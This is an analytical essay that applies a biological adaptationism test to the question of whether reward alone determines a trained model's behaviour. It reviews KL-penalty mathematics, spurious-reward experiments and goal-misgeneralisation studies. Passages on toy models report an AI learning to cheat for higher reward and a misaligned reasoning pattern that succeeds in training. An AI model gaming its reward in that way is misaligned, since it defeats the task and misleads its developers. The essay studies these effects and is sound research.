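Brandon and Rausher also argued that the test favours adaptationism, because a selection model can pass even when a model based on some other single force would fit just as well. Godfrey-Smith (2001) agrees in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*. Orzack and Sober do say that biologists need more data when rival models tie, but Godfrey-Smith points out that their main statement of the test omits this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, O also requires the uncensored model to fail. That seems too strict, because an uncensored model that includes selection always gives the same predictions as the censored model when the other influences are set to zero.

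Godfrey-Smith worries that the two models are unequally complex. A model with more adjustable parts usually fits existing data better, even if the extra parts only capture noise. He suggests also comparing models of similar complexity, such as one that describes selection in great detail and one that describes it more roughly but includes some information about drift. This comparison is fairer, but it doesn't test whether selection is enough. Selection could be the most useful single thing to know about and still leave a lot unexplained. For that test, it seems better to keep the original pair of models and compare their predictions on new data, where fitting noise brings no advantage.

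Godfrey-Smith also separates three views called adaptationism. Empirical adaptationism is a claim about how much selection alone can predict. Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the most important thing for biology to explain, and that selection explains it. Methodological adaptationism is advice to look for adaptations first when studying an organism. Someone can hold one of these views without the others. He reads Richard Dawkins as mainly an explanatory adaptationist, who could accept that selection causes only 1% of molecular change as long as that 1% accounts for apparent design. Orzack and Sober's test bears directly only on the empirical view.

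Novick's *One Kind of Adaptationism* (2026) doubts that the views are so distinct. An optimality model compares a trait with a list of available alternatives, so it can explain why the trait beat those alternatives but not why other possibilities never became available. Novick argues that anyone who then calls selection a sufficient explanation of the trait is treating the first question as the one that matters, which is explanatory adaptationism again. Biologists can still use the test to answer the first question, but they have to say which alternatives they counted as available and why.

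Potochnik accepts that the test is right for one use of optimality models, but thinks biologists seldom use them that way. In what she calls the strong use, a biologist claims that the model represents every important influence on a trait, which requires O. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model represents the role of selection correctly. It can do this even if its prediction differs from the observed value, and the size and direction of the difference may help to identify the other influences. The *Nasonia* model was useful in this way.

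Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, asks whether anybody can test a claim about the overall importance of selection. Suppose a population contains three variants of a trait. Drift eliminates the fittest, and selection then spreads the second fittest through the population. Both events were essential to the outcome, and Zhang sees no sensible way to say which was more important. This situation is common because a rare beneficial mutation survives drift with a probability of only about twice its fitness advantage. A new variant with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 98 times in 100.

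O avoids this difficulty, as Zhang acknowledges, because testing it means comparing predictions with data instead of dividing credit between causes. But the answer still depends on when the explanation starts. Selection is sufficient only if the explanation starts after drift has removed the fittest variant. Brandon and Rausher proposed starting when all the relevant variants exist. Zhang accepts this for a single trait but objects to adding up the results, since one test might cover two decades of bacterial evolution and another 200 million years of fish evolution. Biologists also have no agreed list of all traits from which to draw a fair sample, and those who look for adaptations will tend to find them. These are good reasons to doubt that 50 studies could settle whether selection explains most traits, but researchers can still test O for one trait in one population.

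### Applying the test to a trained model

Orzack and Sober were writing about organisms, so applying their test to AI models extends their work. For a trained model, grade U is the claim that the reward had some effect on a behaviour, and grade I is the claim that predictions get worse if we ignore the reward. Grade O is optimisation dominance, which means that adding the starting model should not improve the prediction.

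The censored model works out what behaviour earns the most reward and predicts that. The uncensored model also uses information about the starting model. Each separately trained model counts as an individual, and an experimenter samples many answers from each one to separate real differences from noise. In the simplest case, let sᵢ be how often starting model i shows some behaviour and bᵢ how often it does so after training. Then

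$$b_i = m + \beta\,(s_i - \bar{s}) + e_i$$

where m is the frequency predicted from the reward, s̄ is the average across starting models and eᵢ is the remaining error. The censored model sets β to zero. If β is 1, the original differences survive in full, and if it is above 1 they grow. With ten starting models, an experimenter could estimate β from nine, predict the tenth, and repeat this for each model in turn. Dominance fails if including β clearly reduces the errors. The uncensored model has only one extra adjustable number, and the comparison uses models that played no part in estimating it, which largely answers Godfrey-Smith's worry about complexity.

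In the tool-use experiment by Hu and colleagues, the Low and High copies ended with similar accuracy, so the individuals nearly agree on that measure. But a reward for correct answers predicts 100% accuracy, and both copies scored about 67%. Strictly, this result supports I and not O. A defender of dominance could argue that 67% is the most the network can achieve, but Orzack and Sober require independent grounds for any new constraint.

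The gap in tool use between the copies widened about fourfold, so O clearly fails. I still holds, because someone who ignored the reward would not have predicted that the High copy would almost stop using its tools. The equation gives a β of about 4, but a line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for that uncensored model. The model also leaves out the main cause, which was how well each copy used its tools, not how often. An experimenter who measured the wrong feature of the starting models could find a β near zero and wrongly conclude that the starting model did not matter. Comparing the trained models with one another guards against this mistake, because they would still differ.

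Arguments about AI differ in which grade they need. A warning that a certain reward will make cheating more common needs only I and a correct account of which behaviour the reward reinforces. This is like Potochnik's weak use. The claim that earlier training in honesty can't affect the finished model needs O.

### Where the analogy weakens

For many behaviours, the censored model is harder to build for AI than for wasps, even though developers know the reward exactly and biologists have to guess what an animal maximises. Hamilton's formula takes a few lines of algebra, but nobody can calculate the best possible response to most requests that people make of a language model.

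Researchers can also put a missing behaviour back into the starting model and train again. This shows whether the starting model made a difference, but not how much of the result came from it and how much from the reward. Biologists usually can't run such a test. In Zhang's example, nobody can restore the lost variant and watch how selection acts on it. Bacteria are a partial exception, because experimenters can evolve them repeatedly from chosen ancestors. Models trained from the same pretrained base still need care, because they may share a trait only because they inherited it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of related species.

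The choice of available alternatives causes more problems for trained models than for organisms. A fair test has to fix the alternatives based on the task and the network, before anyone looks at what a particular starting model does. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model produces, so an experimenter might instead define the optimum as the best behaviour that the starting model ever tries. That would hide the starting model's influence inside the censored model, and dominance might then pass the test only because of this definition.

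A training run also has one reward, but the trained model has an enormous number of behaviours, many of which don't affect that reward. Biologists usually apply optimality models to traits with an obvious bearing on fitness, such as feeding or the sex ratio. A reward for correct mathematical answers may not depend on the trained model's tone, choice of language or opinions on other subjects. If so, the censored model predicts nothing definite about these behaviours, and the reward can't be sufficient to explain them. Counting such behaviours to test whether dominance holds "in general" would run into Zhang's sampling problem, because the result would depend on how finely researchers divided up the behaviours and which ones they measured.

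## What a reward leaves undecided

Two policies are reward-equivalent if they earn the same expected reward in training but differ in some other respect. Suppose a question asks for a fraction equal to one half, and a checker gives a reward of 1 for any correct answer. A model that always writes 1/2 earns the same reward as one that writes 1/2 half the time and 2/4 the other half. Someone who knows only the reward cannot predict which of these models training will produce.

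Ties like this are very common in RLVR. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when a pass-or-fail reward accepts two or more answers, infinitely many policies get a perfect score. One might always give the same correct answer, while another spreads its probability over all of them. A language model's answer includes all the text it writes, so even a sum with one correct result has a huge number of acceptable answers. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) argues that if the checker tests only the final result, the reasoning before it can drift arbitrarily far from ordinary human language.

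### Different rewards with the same best policies

It is easy to confuse reward-equivalence with its converse, in which different rewards share the same best policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of such rewards. If R is the original reward, the new one is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s is the agent's current state, a is its action, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Φ can be any function of the state. Over a whole episode, the Φ added at each step cancels the Φ subtracted at the next, and what remains depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. For example, a developer can give a robot a bonus for moving towards a door if they subtract the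 same amount for moving away, because the robot then gains nothing by walking back and forth.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change could alter the best policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes preserve the best policy in a known environment. In each state, the same actions must remain best and all others must remain worse, but the new reward can change how much worse they are.

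This ambiguity is a problem for anyone inferring a reward from behaviour. Developers start from the reward, and their main difficulty is that many policies can be optimal for the same reward.

Two rewards with the same best policies can still train different models, because real training rarely reaches the best policy. Under a KL penalty, even doubling the reward can change the trained model, because it has the same effect as halving the penalty.

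### Training with a KL penalty

A KL penalty settles ties in favour of the starting model. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, let r(y) be the answer's reward, and let β be the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

where the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard solution. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to each π(y), and set the result to zero:

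$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

The terms β and λ are the same for every answer, so rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers, it follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

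If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, and the two answers keep exactly the ratio they had in the starting model.

Suppose the starting model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two are correct and earn a reward of 1, the third is wrong and earns 0, and β is 0.5. The exponential of the reward divided by β is e² ≈ 7.39 for the correct answers and 1 for the wrong one. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these values gives 4.43, 2.22 and 0.1, and dividing by their total of 6.75 gives new probabilities of about 0.657, 0.328 and 0.015. The wrong answer is now much less likely, but the first answer is still twice as likely as the second.

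A weaker penalty does not change this. As β approaches 0, the probabilities approach 0.667, 0.333 and 0. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model because it is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. A model can therefore reach the exact optimum of its training objective, with a near-perfect score, and still have the starting model's relative probabilities for correct answers.

A defender of dominance could object that exact ties are rare. One style of answer might be slightly more reliable, and that small advantage could decide the outcome. Whether it does depends on β. An advantage of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds of the better answer by only 1.28 when β is 0.04, but by about 22,000 when β is 0.001. The objection is therefore strong when the penalty is very weak and training runs long enough to approach the optimum, but at moderate penalties a near-tie behaves much like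 a tie.

The same β can also have very different effects on different starting models. If the starting model is right with probability A, the optimal policy is right with probability

$$\mu = \frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-A+A\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

For the trained model to get 90% of answers right, β has to be about 0.228 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.455 if it is right half the time. Dymetman warns that experiments which use one β for several starting models are hard to interpret, because the target accuracy then varies with the starting model.

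These formulas assume that the network can represent the ideal policy, and Dymetman gives a small example of what can happen when it can't. A model writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and is right if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. But the trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before, so it can't take the first symbol into account when choosing the third. It can be right every time only if it produces at most three different sequences. With β at 0.5, the sequence 0-0-0 had a probability of 37%. With β at 0.2, three repetitive sequences (0-0-0, 1-1-1 and 2-2-2) together had 97%, and with β at 0.1, 0-0-0 alone had 97%. In the filtered model, the six non-repetitive correct sequences would together have had about 49%.

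The reward was the same for all nine correct sequences, so it can't by itself explain why the model settled on 0-0-0. The network's limits explain much of it. Dymetman expects large language models to narrow their outputs for similar reasons, but presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

The penalty may also act too late. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a penalty weak enough to allow a large improvement also allows the policy to move far from the starting model. The probability of the best answers can then fall exponentially before the penalty noticeably pulls the policy back.

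### Training without a penalty

Some developers leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the simplest model of training, that model's influence on the choice between equally rewarded responses then grows, even though the training objective no longer includes the starting model.

Suppose a model holds a number ηᵢ, called a logit, for each possible answer, and turns these into probabilities:

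$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_k e^{\eta_k}}$$

Its expected reward is R̄ = Σ wₖrₖ. Raising ηᵢ slightly increases wᵢ at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and lowers every other wₖ at the rate wᵢwₖ. Adding up the effects on expected reward gives the update for gradient ascent, the method that moves each logit in the direction that increases expected reward fastest:

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

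An answer's logit thus grows faster if the answer is better than average, and also if the model gives it more often. For two answers i and j that both earn the highest reward r\*, subtracting one update from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar{R})$$

If i starts out more likely than j, the right-hand side is positive as long as the model sometimes gives a worse answer. So i keeps becoming more likely relative to j, even though both answers get the same reward.

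Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* for a model that mixes several fixed policies. They also prove that the probability of each policy that earns less than the maximum reward falls towards zero. The research group Geodesic, in a 2026 post on toy models of reinforcement learning, calls the growing gap between equally good behaviours a rich-get-richer effect.

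The three-answer example shows how strong this effect can be. Its equations can be solved exactly because the sum of the logits stays constant, and so does e^(−η₁) − e^(−η₂), where η₁ and η₂ are the logits of the two correct answers. The probabilities change as follows:

| Stage | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer | Ratio of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2 to 1 |
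| Later | 79% | 20% | 1% | 4 to 1 |
| Later still | 91% | 9% | 0.1% | 10 to 1 |

Between the last two rows, accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, but the ratio of the correct answers more than doubles. An experimenter who watched only the score would think training had almost finished.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leading answer's probability eventually approaches 1. In this example it does. The wrong answer's logit falls without limit and the second answer's can't rise above a fixed level, so the leading answer's must rise without limit to keep the sum of the logits constant.

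*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces this kind of narrowing to the goal of maximising expected reward, and describes a KL penalty as only opposing it. But the details depend on the algorithm. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that under natural gradient ascent, which measures step size by how much the probabilities change, equally rewarded answers keep their starting ratio. Hu and colleagues' tool-use equation has this form, so it predicts no change in tool use if attempts with and without tools succeed equally often.

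A real language model's answers share weights instead of each having a separate logit, so neither version of the mathematics describes one exactly. Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. But the starting model's influence lasts in both versions, which refutes the general argument that enough optimisation must erase it.

Chance can also break ties. Geodesic simulated training from a start where two equally good actions had the same probability, using a finite sample of actions at each step. An action that happened to be sampled more often early on gained an advantage that later updates increased, so different runs ended with very different policies. The final policies varied less with larger samples and smaller steps.

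### When the rarer behaviour earns more

Geodesic also modelled a choice between behaviours with unequal rewards. An AI can try to complete its tasks faithfully, which works on 80% of them, earning 0.8 on average, or it can cheat in a way that always earns 1. If both behaviours start out equally likely, the AI learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare, the AI first learns the faithful behaviour, then switches to cheating with enough further training.

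The update rule above shows how long the switch takes. Once failed attempts have become negligible, let h be the share of attempts that cheat. Then

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = 0.4\,h^2(1-h)^2$$

Because h is squared, it grows very slowly when cheating is rare. If h starts at 1%, it takes about 270 units of time to reach half. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes about 2,530, more than nine times as long. Under natural gradient ascent, starting at 0.1% would take only about 1.5 times as long as starting at 1%.

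In this model, optimisation dominance is true in the long run, because the behaviour with the highest reward always wins eventually. But a real training run ends, and the starting model determines whether the switch to that behaviour happens before then. Anyone who claims that a model "trained hard enough" will do whatever earns the most reward needs to specify how hard is enough. That depends on the starting model's coverage, meaning how much probability it gives to the behaviour that the reward favours.

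Sampling can also prevent the switch. If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer, there is about a 92% chance that it would never appear in the roughly 82,000 answers from Hu and colleagues' run. In some of Geodesic's simulated runs, sampling had the opposite effect: the AI happened to cheat early and then learned to cheat, although the exact equations predicted that it would still be faithful when training stopped.

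### The same score in training, different behaviour elsewhere

Policies can also agree on every training prompt and differ only on other prompts. In Geodesic's last model, an AI has three patterns of thought. An ineffective pattern usually fails. An aligned pattern and a misaligned one succeed equally often in training, but only the aligned one still completes the task in new situations. Because the two successful patterns receive the same reward, they behave mathematically like two equally good answers. Geodesic ran this model from three starting mixtures of the patterns. The rewards during training were indistinguishable, but the AI behaved well afterwards only in the run that started with more of the aligned pattern.

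*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the best-known early experiment of this kind. It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that sought the coin and an agent that ran to the end would have earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They could still play the game well, but they pursued a different goal from the intended one, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

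Counting coins is not enough to detect this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could mean only that the trained agent was better at staying alive. The 2021 experiments made a similar comparison and found that agents missed the coin less often than if they had ignored it completely. The coin probably influenced them somewhat, though much less than the end of the level did.

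More varied training fixed the problem in this game. In the 2021 experiments, agents misgeneralised less often when the coin was placed randomly more often during training. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over only the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Once the coin's position varied, running to the end earned less reward than going for the coin.

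When two behaviours do earn equal reward, which one the model learns may depend on which feature the starting model can detect more easily. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2 had to continue film reviews, and the reward favoured positive text if the prompt had a target feature and negative text if it did not. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10. A misleading second feature, the word "review" beside the rating, appeared whenever the target did, so a model could get full reward by following either.

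The team measured how easily a small classifier could learn to detect each feature from the starting model's internal activity. They then trained GPT-2 and tested it on prompts that had only one of the two features. The easier the target feature was to detect relative to the misleading one, the more reward the trained model earned on these prompts. A researcher could therefore partly predict which feature the model would rely on by examining it before training.

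The team also added training prompts with only the misleading feature, so that the reward no longer fit both features equally. The harder the target was to detect, the more of these prompts the model needed in training to do well on them. It needed none for the easiest targets, but for three progressively harder tasks they had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. The added prompts did not reliably teach the model to follow the target, as results were mixed on prompts with the target alone, which never appeared in training. The team discarded runs that failed to learn the basic task, so the findings apply only to training that worked reasonably well.

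### How earlier goals affect later ones

A model's starting point may come from earlier reinforcement learning. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to navigate mazes and reach an object with a particular shape and colour. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of these on a second object, for 108 agents in total. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 276 pairs of objects included shapes and a colour that no agent had seen in training.

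The agents' choices in these mazes were fairly consistent, even though the rewards in training did not determine what an agent should do there. Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object for each agent. Ignoring near-ties, the scores correctly predicted 89.73% of the agents' preferences between pairs of objects left out of the fitting.

The agents also kept preferences from the first stage after training on the second. One trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither brought any reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about the second goal's new feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which fits what other researchers have found about this type of network.

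Brown and Young then built a model to predict an agent's preferences from its training history, using 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. They compared it with a memoryless version that used only the final stage of training. This resembles the comparison of uncensored and censored models that Orzack and Sober proposed for natural selection. On training histories not used for fitting, the average error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.153 for the full model, 0.207 for the memoryless version, and 0.368 for uniform guessing. The final reward therefore helped predict preferences, but including the earlier training clearly improved the predictions.

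The order of training mattered less, since a version that left it out had an error of 0.155. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so some of the differences between individual agents may be due to chance. The comparison of models is more reliable because it pools hundreds of agents.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues tested the same idea in language models by building a starting model whose mixture of policies they knew. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, on answers from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice science question labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the reverse. Each answer began with the character's name, and after fine-tuning the model answered as each character about half the time.

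The team then applied reinforcement learning using only label A, rewarding correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. When the team trained on label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob, and its accuracy under label A fell to 0.

The model could still answer the questions, since it was answering the same ones under the other label. The original Gemma model had scored 65.1% before any of this training, about the same as the final model under label A, so nobody could have told the two models apart from that score alone.

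Alice earns more reward than Bob under label A, which explains why training favoured Alice. A character who answers correctly under both labels would have earned as much as Alice, so the reward does not explain why the trained model refuses under label B. That refusal comes from the starting model, which had been fine-tuned on no examples of such a character.

The result held in three other models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the largest, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 91.8% under the trained label and fell from 44.3% to zero under the other. The result also held when the team used two different sets of questions instead of the labels. Accuracy on the set left out of reinforcement learning again fell to zero.

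In another version, the characters had no names and differed in the language of their reasoning. The English reasoner answered under label A and refused under label B, and the Chinese reasoner did the reverse. Training on label B, with a reward only for the final answer, raised the share of Chinese reasoning under label A from 40% to 95% and lowered accuracy there from 55% to 11%. The run used a KL penalty (β = 0.04), but this did not preserve the mixture of languages, because the Chinese reasoner received much more reward under label B and the shift to Chinese carried over to prompts outside the training.

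One experiment did include two policies that earned the same reward. Each prompt was labelled with a year, and each of three characters answered questions up to its own cutoff year and refused later ones. The character with a 2024 cutoff supplied 80% of the fine-tuning examples, the 2025 character 15% and the 2026 character 5%. The team then trained the model on questions labelled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 characters both answer these correctly, so the reward did not favour either. If the 2024 character had disappeared and the other two had kept their 3-to-1 ratio, the 2025 character would have ended with a 75% share. It ended with 81%, which is close to that figure but might reflect slight amplification.

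A second round of training, on questions labelled 2026, raised the 2026 character's share to 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero because every character refused them.

These starting models are artificial, and Barzdukas and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such clearly defined characters. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can select among existing policies and leave their other behaviour in place, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

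A defender of dominance can reply that no reward ever applied to the 2027 questions, so the refusals are no evidence against it. That is fair, but it greatly narrows the claim. A perfect training score is evidence of dominance only over behaviour that affects the reward on the training prompts. Many arguments that rely on dominance are about what a model will do after deployment, when it may meet very different prompts. Developers can narrow the gap between training and deployment by making training more varied, as the CoinRun experiments did, but they can't train a model on tasks that don't arise until after training.

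## Training different model families on the same reward

The easiest way to change the starting model is to use models that already exist. An experimenter takes models from several developers, trains them all with the same reward, questions and algorithm, and checks whether they end up behaving alike. Most such experiments compare three freely downloadable model families: Qwen from Alibaba, Llama from Meta, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI.

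### Random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained ten models from these families on mathematics questions. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and repeated the training with five rewards, some of which had little or nothing to do with correctness. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

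| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer, on questions where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance: every answer had a 50% probability of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward therefore produced almost three-quarters of the gain from a correct one. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved clearly under every reward except the random one. By contrast, the two OLMo 2 models, one of which started at 9%, made significant gains only when correct answers earned the reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8%, gained from informative rewards, but spurious rewards generally left the Llama models no better or made them worse.

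Under a random reward, every policy earns the same on average, so any consistent change in behaviour must come from something other than differences in reward. A random-reward run can therefore serve as a baseline, a bit like a population that undergoes genetic drift without selection. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including such a run as a control.

The correct and random rewards changed the model in different ways, so subtracting 21.4 from 29.1 does not show that the correct reward was responsible for only about 8 points. At the start, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. This share fell to 47% after 150 steps with the correct reward, but eventually rose to 95.6% with the random reward.

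The incorrect reward is harder to reconcile with optimisation dominance. The best policy for that reward gives wrong answers to the training questions, yet the model gave more correct answers on the test after training. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still reinforced mostly sound reasoning. A reward that penalises correct answers more directly can badly harm performance. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on arithmetic problems with the usual reward reversed, and its performance quickly collapsed.

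### How a random reward can strengthen a habit

Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not run the Python code it wrote, so it also wrote out the output it predicted. Before training, 61% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28% of those without. The weak and spurious rewards all made code more common, and on average 58% of the gain came from questions where the model switched from ordinary language to code.

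The other families had no such useful habit to strengthen. The instruction-tuned Llama models and OLMo2-7B never wrote code on these problems. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

Shao and colleagues tested whether code caused the improvement by making each model begin its answers with a sentence saying it would use Python. Without further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code therefore probably explains much of Qwen's improvement, but not all of it. When the team withheld rewards from any answer containing Python, the box-only reward no longer raised scores, but incorrect rewards still raised them on MATH-500. The team suspects that training also strengthened other helpful habits, such as avoiding repetition.

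This still leaves the question of how a random reward could favour code, or anything else. How often the model gives an answer doesn't explain it, because GRPO compares each reward with the group average. The most common answers therefore receive the most rewards by chance but also the most penalties, and on average the two cancel.

Shao and colleagues' explanation is GRPO's cap on the size of each update. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the cap set at 20%, the average update under random rewards is

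$$\mu\,\nabla\rho \times \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -1 & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

where ∇ρ is the direction that makes the token more likely and μ is a positive number. Between the limits, upward and downward pushes cancel. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, the cap blocks further upward pushes and leaves only the downward ones. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, the reverse happens.

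These limits affect rare and common tokens differently. If a token starts with a probability of 0.02, training pushes it back down as soon as it passes 0.024. If a token starts at 0.85, its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so training never pushes it back down in this way. Training does push it back up if it falls below 0.68. Over many updates, common tokens should gain at the expense of rare ones, and the model's existing habits should get stronger.

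When the team removed the cap, random rewards no longer improved the average score reliably, although a few runs did well by chance. Two of their three ways of removing it also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the cap.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same model and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without the cap and sometimes fell with it. The cap also affected at most 0.2% of tokens, which they calculate is too few to drive learning. They propose instead that random rewards help models that already answer most of the training questions correctly. One test used a version of Llama trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model. Without the cap, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, but then training became unstable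 and the score dropped sharply. The score also improved with the cap.

However, their theory can explain only why a strong model's score fluctuates less under random rewards, not why it rises. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, accurate rewards would give those answers a total credit of n(G − n)/G, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues show that random rewards reduce this credit by the same amount on average, so the average push towards correct answers is zero for both strong and weak models. The mechanism is still unsettled, though both teams found that the same random reward helps some starting models and not others.

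### Test questions seen in pretraining

Qwen's pretraining text probably included many of the MATH-500 questions. Wu and colleagues gave models only the first 60% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of questions from May 2025, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

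Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards mainly help Qwen recall answers from its training data. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in that data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

There is very strong evidence that Qwen had seen the test, but weaker evidence that recall explains the gain, because long calculations with decimal answers differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could still answer familiar questions after they changed the numbers, which it could not do by reciting a stored answer. But it stopped writing code when they retold the question as a different story. It may have learned in pretraining to solve familiar kinds of question with code, in which case the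 memory and code explanations overlap.

Results on the AIME, a hard American school maths competition, fit either explanation. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 questions by 10.2 points. On the 2025 questions, written after the model's release, rewards other than the correct one changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each year's set has only 30 questions, so small differences are weak evidence.

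Chen and colleagues say that contamination can't be the whole explanation, because their Llama model improved too. But they also report signs that both the original Llama and the model it learned from had seen MATH-500, so the improvement is weak evidence for their claim. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation and traces it to particular layers of Qwen's network. However, the paper assumes much of what it needs to prove, because it treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as one that had leaked into pretraining.

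Qwen's starting score was also misleadingly low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao and colleagues, reports that replacing the default prompt with an irrelevant one raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model up to the level it could already reach without the standard chat formatting. So almost any change to its default way of answering might have looked like an improvement.

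If contamination caused the gains from random rewards, those gains are weak evidence about mathematical ability. They are still evidence against the claim that optimisation pressure dominates a trained model's behaviour, because what a model memorised in pretraining is part of the starting model.

### The choice of training questions

Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the training questions. They reproduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement with 100 mathematics questions. With 10,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, the model barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. Its entropy stayed low with the mathematics questions but jumped at the first step with the chatbot prompts, meaning that its choice of tokens became much less certain.

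Training on a narrow set of questions does not help every model. In the narrow run described earlier, OLMo 3's accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 86% to about 32%. Its entropy also fell slightly, so it was becoming more certain of its answers while getting many more of them wrong.

Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards on narrow questions strengthen whatever answers the model already tends to give, which helps only if those answers are correct. This fits Qwen better than OLMo 3. OLMo 3 started at 86%, so it already tended to answer most of these problems correctly, and strengthening that tendency should have kept its score high. It may have been mostly wrong on the 100 training questions and carried those errors over to other problems, or the training may have damaged it in some other way.

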